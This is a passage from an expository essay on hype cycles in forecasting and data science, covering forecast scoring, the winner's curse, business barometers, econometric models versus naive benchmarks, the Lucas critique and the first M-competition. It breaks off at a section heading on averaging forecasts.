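# Hype cycles in forecasting and data science: waves of new models and why many later fail

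## The claimed pattern, and how a forecasting model is judged

A forecasting model uses past data to predict what will happen next, such as how much it will rain tomorrow, how much a shop will sell next month or how likely a borrower is to default. Companies have sold such models since at least the 1920s, when subscribers paid for "business barometers", indexes meant to spot booms and slumps in advance. Econometric models (systems of equations for a whole economy) came later, followed by neural networks, big data, machine learning and now large language models. Each drew money and attention, and critics say each followed the same pattern of hype and later failure.

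The statistician Jerome Friedman described a version of this pattern in *Comment* (2006), in which developers champion a new method as a "magic bullet", gurus gather disciples, practitioners adopt the method uncritically, and realism sets in later. He was replying to Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), which argued that much of the apparent gain from newer classifiers (models that sort cases into classes, such as good and bad borrowers) might be an illusion. O'Reilly's *Rebranding Data* claims more bluntly that predictive analytics, big data, data science, machine learning and AI are much the same field, renamed every few years to renew the hype.

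Put as a claim that evidence could support or sink, the pattern has four steps.

1. Money and attention surge towards a new kind of model. Spending, job advertisements and counts of papers can show a surge, or can show ordinary steady growth. Names are a trap here. If O'Reilly is right that companies moved the same spending from "big data" to "data science", a count of the older phrase would record a crash that never reached the budgets.
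2. Many candidate models appear, each a would-be replacement for the incumbent, the method already in use. A wave with only two or three serious candidates would count against this step. Published counts probably run low, because developers seldom report the versions they dropped.
3. A few candidates beat the incumbent. This needs a comparison on equal terms, and the step can fail in either direction. If no candidate wins, the wave was empty. If most of them win, the new approach was simply better.
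4. The winners later lose their advantage. Showing this takes a second measurement, with the same score on later data. A lead that lasts through years of routine use counts against it.

Hype alone does not show whether a new method is a real advance. Friedman accepted most of Hand's complaints but held that people can oversell good methods too. He pointed out that many methods proposed as new in the distant past are now forgotten, while logistic regression and decision trees are still in common use.

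The best-known description of such waves is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. It describes how expectations of a technology change over five phases. According to Gartner, an Innovation Trigger first generates publicity, often before a usable product exists. Early successes then lead to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, and interest falls in the Trough of Disillusionment as trials fail to deliver. Companies learn where the technology helps on the Slope of Enlightenment, and mainstream adoption takes off on the Plateau of Productivity. Fortune (2016) reported that a Gartner research director put machine learning at peak hype in 2016. None of the phases refers to accuracy, so a model could forecast equally well at the peak and in the trough. Unlike the four-step pattern, the curve ends in recovery. However, the speaker in Gartner's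 *Understanding the Hype Cycle* concedes that some technologies never leave the trough, and critics dispute whether most technologies follow the curve.

### Keeping score

A common score for forecasts of a quantity is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. If the true figure is 8, forecasts of 10 and 6 both miss by 2, as *Error measures* illustrates. Suppose a model forecasts that a shop will sell 10, 11 and 10 loaves on three days, and the shop sells 8, 12 and 9. The misses are 2, 1 and 1, so the MAE is 4/3, or about 1.33 loaves.

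Whether an MAE of 1.33 is good depends on how hard loaf sales are to predict. To judge that, we can compare the model with a naive benchmark, a forecast so simple that any useful model must beat it. The usual benchmark predicts that the next value will equal the last one. If the shop sold 9 loaves the day before the first forecast, the naive forecasts are 9, 8 and 12, the misses are 1, 4 and 3, and the MAE is 2.67. The model's error is half that, but three days are far too few to trust the comparison.

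The naive benchmark, which repeats the last observed value, is harder to beat than it looks. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, give the example of a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step. No method can truly beat the naive forecast on such a series, and any that appears to has been lucky. Stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks. On a chart, the naive forecast looks skilful because its line closely follows the real series, one step behind. Sales with a yearly pattern need a different benchmark, such as the value from the same season last year. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly find inadequate benchmarks in papers at top AI conferences, including some that won prizes.

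For forecasts of a probability, the standard measure is the Brier score. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if rain falls and 0.49 if the day stays dry. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten actual forecasts from a spell in which it rained three times. They scored 0.095, against 0.21 for saying "30%" on every occasion. (Brier's own figures are 0.19 and 0.42, because he also added the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles everything.)

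Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% and forecasts 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21. Forecasting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. A Brier score still has to be compared with a benchmark, because for an event that happens one time in a hundred, a person who always forecasts 1% will score about 0.01 while knowing nothing about any particular case.

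### Testing on the past and on the future

A flexible enough model can score well on the data that shaped it by fitting accidents of that sample that will not recur. This is called overfitting, and the standard safeguard is an out-of-sample test, which uses data that played no part in building or choosing the model. People tend to forget that data used to choose the model must also be excluded. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical group that builds a rain model on data from 2000 to 2020 and tests it on 2021 to 2025, but also uses its scores on those later years to decide which inputs to keep. Because the test years helped shape the model, it does much worse in use than the test suggested.

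Most out-of-sample tests are backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if their outcomes were unknown. In a live test, forecasters record their predictions before the outcomes exist. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call the live test the gold standard, but it can take months or years, while a backtest produces results immediately.

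That speed brings a risk of data leakage, where information that nobody would have had at forecast time gets into the training or the test. Hewamalage and colleagues mention mundane cases, such as analysts who smooth a whole series before splitting it into training and test parts, so that each training value contains some information from the future. They also mention "one-day-ahead" models whose inputs include totals for the full day, which do not exist until midnight. The test questions themselves can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is running in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026 and that answer could not yet be confirmed.

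According to *FinForesight* (2026), it remains unclear whether even controlled backtests reliably reflect live performance in financial forecasting. One way around the problem is to wait for new data. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on data that did not yet exist.

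### Four outcomes that people call failure

When people say that a forecasting model failed, they may mean any of four things, and these bear on the pattern in different ways.

A false win is an advantage that disappears when the comparison is fair. Aitken and colleagues imagine a startup whose rainfall model beats the historical average by 30%. An official pays millions for it, unaware that free models beat the same average by 45%. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank models by absolute error after tuning only their own model to minimise it, which makes the comparison unfair. *It's TIME* (2026) reports that gains on popular time-series benchmarks have become so small that it is increasingly hard to tell real progress from noise or quirks of the data, and that large models have probably been trained on some of the public test sets. A false win does not fit the third step of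 the pattern, in which a model loses its lead, because the model never had one.

The fourth step, decay, is the shrinking of a real advantage over time. Hand had records of 92,258 people who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He built a simple linear rule and a more elaborate decision tree on early customers, then ran both unaltered on later ones. The tree started out ahead, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer because the customers were changing, which statisticians call distribution shift. A bank needs two years to learn which two-year loans went bad, and by then roughly the 40,000th customer was applying, so the tree would have come into use just as its advantage ran out. Hand concluded that a model's fine detail is the first part to become outdated and that simple models deteriorate less. Friedman doubted that this holds in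 general, since most modern methods have a setting that makes them fit the data less closely.

A model can also be overtaken by better ones without becoming less accurate. This is a sign of progress. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936, misclassified 8.3% of cases on an image-segmentation data set that Hand examined, while the best method he could find misclassified 1.4%. Hand and Friedman measured this progress differently. Always guessing the most common class gives an error of 76%, so Hand calculated that Fisher's method already achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing. Friedman replied that Fisher's method made nearly six times as many mistakes as the best one, and that if a zip-code reader makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. Hand, in his *Rejoinder* (2006), agreed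 that substantial advances had taken place.

A forecast can be accurate and still bring no practical gain. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a minister checks that a leading global model has a low rainfall error and sends its forecasts to farmers, who need dry days for the harvest. Like several top AI weather models, it tends to predict drizzle on days that stay dry. This barely affects its error score, but the model predicts more than twice as many wet days as occur, so the farmers see few days on which they could harvest.

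### The winner's curse

Weak benchmarks and leaked data produce false wins through mistakes, but luck can produce them even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an incumbent has an MAE of 10 and 100 candidates are exactly as good. Any test of limited length is noisy, so suppose the candidates' measured MAEs are independent and normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of 100 such scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The best candidate will therefore score about 10 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.75, which looks like a 12.5% improvement. On fresh data, the same model will score 10 on average.

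This is the winner's curse, which takes its name from auctions, where the winning bidder has often misjudged the value of the prize. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it afflicts decision-making generally, whenever people rank options by uncertain estimates and pick the top one. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the average maximum of N independent draws:

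E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) · z(1 − 1/N) + γ · z(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With N = 100 the two z-values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the formula gives 2.53, slightly above the exact 2.51. The exact values give these results for the example:

| Equally good candidates | Luck of the best, in standard deviations | Its measured MAE | Apparent gain |
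|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.75 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.4 | 16% |

Testing more models produces more impressive false wins, even if nobody cheats. A hundred teams can each run one honest test, and the best result is the one that gets attention. Luck alone can therefore produce the last three steps of the four-step pattern: many models, a few that beat the incumbent, and a later disappointment. A critic who says that a wave's winners decayed first has to show that they were really better than the incumbent to begin with.

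The example overstates the effect because it assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Models scored on the same test data tend to be lucky together. If half of the noise variance is common to all 100 candidates, the best one will score about 9.1 instead of 8.75. A longer test also reduces the effect, since four times as much data halves the noise and moves the best score from 8.75 to about 9.4. Smith and Winkler found that the curse weakens when the options truly differ, and Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this after correcting an error in their simulation.

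The problem remains even when one model is better than the rest. If one of the 100 candidates has a true MAE of 9 and the other 99 have a true MAE of 10, the better model is 10% more accurate, but with the original noise it ranks first only about one time in three. The rest of the time, one of the other 99 ranks first by luck.

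## Business barometers and large computer models, 1919–1979

The best known of the business barometers was the Harvard Economic Service, which economists at Harvard University launched in 1919. Businessmen paid $100 a year for it, or about $623 in 1986 prices, and received a weekly letter with the index and a forecast, as well as a quarterly statistical review (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986, *Forecasting the Depression*). Its many rivals included Roger Babson's organisation, which employed dozens of statisticians and clerks and kept regional sales offices, and the systems of Irving Fisher of Yale and James Brookmire (Financial History, 2026). The Harvard service also had standing abroad, and its director made collaborative agreements with John Maynard Keynes, among others (Friedman, 2009, *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting*).

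### Three curves and the crash of 1929

Warren Persons, the Harvard statistician who designed the index, explained its construction in *Interpretation of the Index of General Business Conditions* (1922). He took twelve series for the years 1903 to 1914, such as pig-iron production and interest rates. He fitted a straight line to each series to represent long-run growth, expressed every month as a percentage of that line, and subtracted the usual seasonal pattern. He hoped that what remained was the business cycle. He then sorted the series into three groups by when they peaked and bottomed out, and averaged each group into a curve. Curve A, "speculation", consisted mainly of stock and bond prices. Curve B, "business", covered production, wholesale prices and payments through banks outside New York. Curve C, "money", covered interest rates and bank lending.

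Curve A turned first, then B, then C. The Harvard analysts read a fall in A as a sign that business would start to decline in six to twelve months. They also used C, since business had tended to recover after interest rates fell. In the second half of 1921, for example, A was rising and C was falling steeply. In 1904, 1908 and 1910–11, business had improved ten to twelve months after a marked fall in rates began, so Persons expected a substantial improvement. The American economy recovered strongly in 1922.

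Persons found the sequence by grouping the series by their timing in 1903–14, so the curves for those years were bound to follow one another in the right order. Those years contained only three cycles. Fair and colleagues point out that the index's remarkable fit before the First World War came from an exhaustive search through the same years' data. Persons said that the old order had returned after the war, but he had only about three years of evidence for it.

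The service did see some trouble coming in 1929. In April it warned of "some recession", and in May it wrote that signs of one "continue to pile up". By September, with stock prices rising again, it had softened its tone. About ten days before the crash it saw no sign of serious consequences for business, and on 2 November it told subscribers that the recession was not the forerunner of a depression. In December it forecast a recovery the next spring. It was still promising recovery in August 1930, and in June 1931 it concluded that improvement had already begun. Its letters turned bleak only in the last months of 1931. The indices stopped that year, after thirteen years of publication.

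Economic historians have often treated this as a scandal. Sambor (2017) argues that John Kenneth Galbraith and Charles Kindleberger distorted the service's motives and legacy by linking the misery of the 1930s to the greed and overreach of forecasters. According to one story, the service also hid a correct forecast. W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, told students that a statistical assistant had seen a sharp downturn in the charts in the summer of 1929. He suppressed her finding, partly because he saw no support for it in current business. He also feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could do harm, through a feedback effect in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts.

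Fair and colleagues tested the story by applying modern statistical methods to Harvard's own curves, using only data available at each date. One version of their model, starting in July 1929, forecast a fall of almost 15% in industrial production over two years, which gives Crum's assistant mild support. But that forecast depended on a 10% drop in curve A between March and June that other stock indexes do not show, and by October the same model's forecast was optimistic. The other versions did not predict a collapse, and after the crash the statistical models kept forecasting an end to the decline, as the Harvard letters had. Fisher, who used different indexes and a more explicit theory, was even more optimistic. Fair and colleagues conclude that the optimism was not unreasonable given the data.

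That clears the forecasters of incompetence, but it is weak evidence for the barometer's value. Over the 1920s, a simple extrapolation of industrial production from its own last two months had a typical error of about 2.5%. Adding all three Harvard curves cut this to 2.2%, but that calculation used the curves' values for the month being explained, which is more information than a subscriber would have had.

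### Cowles checks the stock-pickers

The crash also led Alfred Cowles, a wealthy investor, to ask whether the experts he read had any skill. For *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933), he gathered the records of 45 professional agencies to test whether fire insurance companies and financial services could pick better shares than average, and whether forecasters could predict the market as a whole. According to Indexology Blog's *Eighty One Years Later* (2013), more than 7,500 recommendations and transactions were tabulated by hand over four and a half years, and Cowles compared the results with what the market averages would have earned.

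The sixteen financial services trailed the average share by 1.43% a year, and the twenty fire insurers trailed it by 1.20%. Twenty-four publications that forecast the whole market did about 4% a year worse than the average of random decisions. Some individual records looked good, so Cowles drew cards to generate random track records and see how good the luckiest would look if nobody had any skill. The best forecasters did little or no better than the best random records. This was another case of the winner's curse, which Cowles tested for about three decades before the computer models of the 1960s.

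Cowles also examined William Peter Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor who used the "Dow Theory" of market trends, and found that following Hamilton's calls from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% for simply holding shares. Cowles's work has flaws. In *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, Dimanid and Veloce relay a later objection that he did not adjust for risk, although Hamilton's followers would have been out of the market part of the time. They add that in 1944 Cowles accepted that one unnamed forecaster had a long record of success that chance could not explain, though his result for the profession as a whole is harder to dispute.

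### Models of the whole economy

Cowles put some of his fortune into the Cowles Commission, a research institute that became a centre for econometrics, the statistical estimation of economic relationships. Lawrence Klein published early models of the American economy there in 1950. Klein and his successors wanted equations that explained why economic curves moved, whereas the barometer makers had looked for curves that moved in sequence, whatever the reason.

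An econometric model has behavioural equations, which describe how people and firms act, and identities, which are true by definition. The smallest example has one of each:

consumption = 20 + 0.75 × income

income = consumption + investment + government spending

The modeller estimates the 20 and the 0.75 from past data. If investment and government spending total 100, the only income that satisfies both equations is 480. If the government spends 10 more, income rises to 520. The model therefore produces both a forecast and an answer to a policy question, and governments valued the policy answer as much as the forecast. Government spending is what modellers call an exogenous input, meaning that the model does not explain it and somebody has to supply its value.

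Real models did this for wages, prices, housing, imports, taxes and interest rates, and the largest had hundreds of equations, which only a computer could solve together. The Commerce Department ran one model, and the Federal Reserve sponsored another with economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. The Brookings Institution housed a third, larger than its predecessors. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent, two critics of this style of economics, counted government's growing reliance on technical economists among its main results, as quoted in Backhouse and Cherrier's history of the Federal Reserve's model. Companies bought forecasts too. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School sold its own, and by 1972 Michael Evans, who had helped build the Wharton model, was working at Chase Econometric Associates. In 1979 the publisher McGraw-Hill bought Data Resources, which the Harvard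 economist Otto Eckstein had co-founded in 1969, for about $100 million.

### Against simple extrapolation

Carl Christ tested an early Klein model around 1950 and found that it forecast no better than naive benchmarks. Twenty years later, *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972) repeated the test on seven newer models of modest size, each explaining between 4 and 31 variables. Cooper re-estimated them all on the same 1949–1960 data and compared their forecasts over the next 20 quarters.

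His benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts a series as a weighted sum of its own recent values, in this case from up to eight quarters. It contains no economics. It is also tougher than the usual naive benchmark, which is the special case in which the latest value has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Cooper's summary table lists 33 variables or groups of variables, with the best forecaster of each. They sort as follows for the forecast period:

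| Type of variable | Autoregression best | One of the models best | Examples of a model's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and spending | 5 | 9 | Real GNP, business investment, imports |
| Incomes, jobs and taxes | 6 | 4 | Corporate profits |
| Prices | 3 | 1 | Overall price level |
| Interest rates and liquid assets | 4 | 1 | Corporate bond rate |
| All | 18 | 15 | |

(Cooper's text differs from the table on a few rows, and it ranks the autoregression best for corporate profits.) Gross national product (GNP) was the main measure of the economy's output.

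The comparison behind the eighteen-to-fifteen result favoured the models. It set a single method, the autoregression, against the best of up to seven models for each variable, chosen after the event. No user could have known in advance which to pick, and earlier results seem to have been little help. A model beat the autoregression on 11 rows during the years used for estimation, but only two of those models still came first on the same row in the forecast period: the Fromm model for real GNP and the Liu model for consumer durables. The Liu model had been best on six rows and stayed best on only one. Cooper also found that most of the models' equations had shifted between the two periods, and concluded that the models were not, in general, better than mechanical methods.

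Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, made a similar comparison using the Federal Reserve's much larger model. His benchmarks were ARIMA models, a flexible family of extrapolation methods that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins had recently popularised. The large model fitted the estimation period better, but the ARIMA models had smaller errors for most variables in the quarters that followed. Narasimham, Castellino and Singpurwalla, in *On the Predictive Performance of the BEA Quarterly Econometric Model*, cite a similar comparison for the Wharton model and add their own for the Commerce Department's model.

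Stephen Goldfeld, whose own model was among the seven, pointed out in a published reply that Cooper had forecast only one quarter ahead, where an autoregression is strongest. For real GNP, an autoregression's average error rose from $3.6 billion one quarter ahead to $14.4 billion six quarters ahead, while the Commerce Department model's rose from $2.4 billion to $5.8 billion. Goldfeld added that Cooper had re-estimated the models mechanically, sometimes over the Korean War years that their builders had deliberately left out, and had changed some of them. Cooper had, for example, entered Goldfeld's spending equations in current dollars when the originals used inflation-adjusted dollars.

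The horizon figures overstate how well the model would forecast in practice. They come from simulations that used the true values of its exogenous inputs, which a real forecaster doesn't have, and Goldfeld himself said this gives such models undue credit. *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Haitovsky, Treyz and Su, 1974) examined the Commerce Department model's record from 1967 to 1969, again with the true inputs and also with the adjustments its forecasters had made at the time. Four quarters ahead, the model's average error for real GNP was $10.1 billion, against $16.9 billion for an autoregression. For GNP in current dollars, the autoregression's error was $4.9 billion, against $19.4 billion for the model. The late 1960s had no recession, which helped any method that extrapolated a trend. In simulations of the less stable years from 1953 to 1961, both the autoregressions and the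 Wharton model did much worse.

The large computer models were better at forecasting some quantities over longer horizons, mostly those adjusted for inflation, but an analyst with a desk calculator could match them on much of the rest.

### What the clients were paying for

Everyone who sold forecasts adjusted what their equations produced. Each quarter, the staff compared the equations with recent data and the news, then added or subtracted amounts until the forecast looked sensible to them. Haitovsky and colleagues recovered these adjustments for the Wharton forecasts issued between 1966 and 1969 and reran the model without them. The table gives the average error for GNP in billions of dollars. GNP was then around $900 billion.

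| Wharton forecast | Next quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Equations alone | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| Equations, corrected mechanically for their recent errors | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Equations with the forecasters' own adjustments | 3.8 | 12.6 |

A mechanical correction removed most of the next-quarter error, because the equations had been wrong in the same direction for some time. Human judgement removed more, and it still halved the error a year ahead. Replacing the forecasters' guesses about exogenous inputs with the correct values unexpectedly raised the next-quarter error from 3.8 to 6.0. The most likely explanation is that the forecasters had tuned their adjustments to match a view they already held of where the economy was going, so better inputs moved the forecast away from that view.

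That makes it hard to tell what the model contributed. The adjusted Wharton and Commerce Department forecasts were mostly better than those of three groups of forecasters who relied on judgement. The main exception was one group's real GNP forecasts. This is some evidence that working with a model helps, but the General Electric Company's forecasts, which came from a statistical method with no economic structure, were about as good. *A Comparision of Eleven Econometric Models of the United States* (1973) described the models' errors in simulations as relatively low and indicative of strong performance, but the simulations covered the same years that the modellers had used to build the models, so they are weak evidence of forecasting ability.

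### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, objected instead to using the models to choose policy. He was generous about their short-term accuracy, and argued that critics' need for ever more sophisticated "naive" benchmarks was a tribute to the models.

He argued that the equations in a model summarise decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms produce, and that those decisions depend on what people expect. Those expectations depend on the policy people are living under. A change of policy will therefore change the equations, and a simulation that holds them fixed will give the wrong answer, however well they fitted the past.

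The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s read it as a menu from which a government could choose lower unemployment at the price of more inflation. Lucas offered another explanation for the pattern. A seller who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell at once whether customers want more of it, in which case she should produce more, or whether all prices are rising, in which case she should not. She splits the difference. Only unexpected inflation fools her, so in his simplified model

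output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond to a better price for their own goods, and θ is the share of a price surprise they attribute to their own market. If relative prices vary a lot and the general price level varies little, θ is close to one.

Suppose β is 1 and θ is 0.5, and that for years inflation has varied around an average of 2%, which is what people expect. An economist plots the data and finds that output above trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The line fits well and implies that steady inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend permanently, so the government decides to try it.

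| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output above trend, by the old line | Actual output above trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year, old policy | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| First year of new policy | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Once people have adjusted | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The model looks right for a year. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and the extra output disappears while the inflation remains. An economist who re-estimates the line on the new data will get 0.5 × inflation − 3. The slope can change too. If the new policy triples the variance of the general price level, θ falls from one half to one quarter, because sellers learn that a higher price usually reflects general inflation rather than stronger demand for their own product. Surprise inflation then raises output only half as much as before.

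Lucas thought the errors could be large elsewhere too, such as in estimates of how much a tax credit stimulates business investment. Economists had made these estimates by assuming that firms saw each change in the credit as permanent. But firms that know a credit is temporary have a reason to invest before it ends. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, he calculated an effect roughly 4.5 times the standard estimate.

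This is a form of distribution shift, though unusually the model's user causes it. It also explains why the Wharton forecasters' adjustments worked. If the equations drift slowly, someone who keeps correcting them for recent errors can forecast the next few quarters well, and Lucas described the forecasters as doing this. He argued that their success was not evidence that the models could be used to compare policies.

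A real economy may not immediately behave like the last row of the table. Economists could test this after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve abruptly changed course to bring inflation down. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found little evidence that the change had directly shifted the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift substantially. Bond traders seem to have adjusted faster than people setting wages and prices, so the critique mattered sooner in some equations than in others.

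### Lee's *Requiem* for urban models

City planners had their own boom in the 1960s, when the federal government funded computer models meant to simulate where a metropolitan area's people and firms would settle, how they would travel, and what a new road or renewal scheme would do. Pittsburgh and San Francisco were among the cities with such projects. The planning scholar Douglass Lee declared the effort a failure in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), which planners still cite.

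Lee listed seven sins of the models. They tried to reproduce too much of a city at once and to serve too many purposes (hypercomprehensiveness), but their results were too coarse for officials' decisions (grossness). They needed enormous amounts of data (hungriness). Their equations often did something other than what their builders claimed (wrongheadedness), and so many parts interacted that nobody could trace an odd result to its cause (complicatedness). Rounding and the computer's step-by-step solution methods added errors (mechanicalness). They also cost a great deal (expensiveness). Lee recommended starting with a particular policy problem and building the simplest model that could help with it.

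Most of these complaints are about usefulness and could apply even to an accurate model. Many of the urban models never got far enough for anyone to compare a forecast with an outcome, so they had no accuracy record. The economic models, by contrast, produced forecasts every quarter.

Lee had not changed his mind by 1994, when he published "Retrospective on Large-Scale Urban Models". Computing had become far cheaper, which weakened his complaint about expense, but he still found the models too opaque for outsiders to check. By then the models were being revived, because federal laws on clean air and transport in 1990 and 1991 pushed regions to consider land use and traffic together. Traffic models had never fallen out of use. Planners still rely on them to estimate how many trips people will make, where they will go, whether they will drive or ride transit, and which route they will take.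 The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1962 had made a continuing planning process a condition of federal road money in larger urban areas, which gave agencies a reason to maintain these models whether or not the forecasts were good.

### How the period fits the four steps

Money and attention surged into subscription forecasting services in the 1920s and into computer models from the 1960s. There were also many models, perhaps a dozen serious national ones by the early 1970s, though far fewer than in later waves.

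The pattern starts to fit less well at the third step. The barometer was never shown to beat simple extrapolation, and the stock-pickers Cowles studied were behind from the start, so their failures count as false wins. The econometric models had real advantages, particularly in forecasting real GNP several quarters ahead, and their adjusted forecasts mostly beat unaided judgement, but much of that advantage depended on human adjustment.

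The evidence for decay at the fourth step is thin. Cooper's changing winners look more like luck and unstable equations than like an established lead wearing away, and no study here follows one model's lead over the same benchmark long enough to show it shrinking. Lucas did give a reason to expect decay when policy changes, but what followed in practice was closer to maintenance and replacement. The Federal Reserve used its large model until 1996, then replaced it with FRB/US, whose equations treat expectations explicitly. Its staff still use FRB/US. Large models did suffer a lasting loss of prestige. By the end of the 1970s, forecasters had good reason to suspect that a simple method could match a complicated one, and they would soon test this on hundreds of series at a time.

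## Forecasting competitions and the first neural networks, 1979–2000

Businesses and governments often need forecasts for thousands of series at once, such as the monthly sales of every product in a warehouse. A statistician can build a separate model for each series, or a computer can apply one simple rule to all of them. In the 1970s many academic statisticians preferred separate models, especially the ARIMA models of Box and Jenkins, which had already matched or beaten much larger econometric models. In the Box-Jenkins method, an analyst studies charts of a series, picks a suitable ARIMA model, estimates it and checks what it leaves unexplained.

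The usual simple rule was exponential smoothing, which moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest value:

next forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

The computer picks α, a number between 0 and 1, by trying many values on past data. Suppose α is 0.3 and a shop forecast sales of 10 loaves but sold 8. The next forecast is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. If the shop then sells 12, the forecast rises to 10.18. Every past value counts, but its weight shrinks by 30% each day. When α is 1, the method gives the naive forecast.

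This basic version, called single exponential smoothing, predicts the same value for every future period. Holt's version adds a trend, and a damped version lets the trend flatten out over time. For seasonal data, forecasters divide each value by a seasonal index (1.2 for a month that usually runs 20% above average), smooth the result and multiply the forecast by the index for the month being predicted.

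### The quarrel at the Royal Statistical Society

In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger presented a comparison of forecasting methods on 106 series to the Royal Statistical Society. According to *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, by the forecasting researcher Hyndman, they found that combining forecasts from different methods improved accuracy. One listener called combined methods "non-starters". Another, Maurice Priestley, argued that if the Box-Jenkins analyst had found the right model, its forecast would already be optimal, so combining it with others could not help. The argument is valid, but it assumes that a right model exists and that the analyst can find it. Hyndman thinks this assumption is absurd, because real data come from processes more complicated than any model.

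Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon returned to the Society five years later with 111 series and many more methods. In *Accuracy of Forecasting* (1979) they reported that simple methods such as exponential smoothing were at least as accurate as ARIMA models. The statistician Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins, "if properly applied", could do worse than so many simple methods, and suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures". Another discussant wondered whether they had chosen poor starting values. Priestley still held that performance depended on identifying the model that a series followed, and Makridakis and Hibon replied that "empirical evidence is in disagreement with his theoretical arguments". Nearly forty years later, in Foresight's *M4 Competition*, Makridakis was still complaining that eminent statisticians had told him he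 did not know how to use the sophisticated methods.

Chatfield's objection was reasonable in principle, because one person running every method will probably run some of them badly. Goldfeld had made a similar complaint about Cooper's test of the econometric models. The remedy was to let specialists run their own methods.

### The first M-competition

Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) reported the results of what forecasters now call the M-competition, or M1, in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*. They collected 1,001 series from firms, industries and national statistics, of which 617 were monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. They held back the last 18 months, eight quarters or six years of each series, and seven experts forecast those values with 24 methods. The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* lists these as 15 methods and nine variations.

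Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so forecasting all 1,001 would have taken one person about half a year of full-time work. The organisers therefore tested it and two other methods on a sample of 111 series. Most of the other methods ran automatically.

An average error in tonnes cannot be added to an average error in dollars, so the organisers needed scores that worked across series. They used five:

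- the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the true value, so that forecasting 10 when the answer is 8 counts as 25%
- the median of those percentages, which a few disasters barely affect
- the mean squared error, which punishes large misses heavily
- each method's average rank
- the percentage of cases in which one method beat another

The ranking of methods changed with the score, which gives anyone promoting a method some freedom to choose a flattering one.

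Across all the data, none of the leading methods had a significantly better average rank than single exponential smoothing with a seasonal adjustment. On the 111-series sample, Box-Jenkins ranked 0.09 places worse than this simple method, well short of the 0.36 needed for statistical significance. But on the yearly series in that sample, Holt's method ranked 2.2 places better than single smoothing, probably because yearly figures often grow steadily and single smoothing ignores growth. On the monthly series in the full set, four methods more elaborate than single smoothing, including Holt's, did slightly but significantly worse. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophisticated methods have no advantage when data contain a lot of randomness, as monthly figures and those of individual firms do.

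Complex methods did not reliably beat simple ones in M1, but the best choice depended on the data and on how far ahead the forecast looked. Armstrong and Lusk (1983) collected responses in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, where one concern was that some of M1's authors had a stake in the methods. Robert Carbone, Rudolf Lewandowski and Emanuel Parzen had each entered a method of their own. Newbold objected to using a single competition to settle such a complicated question.

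### Why averaging forecasts helps

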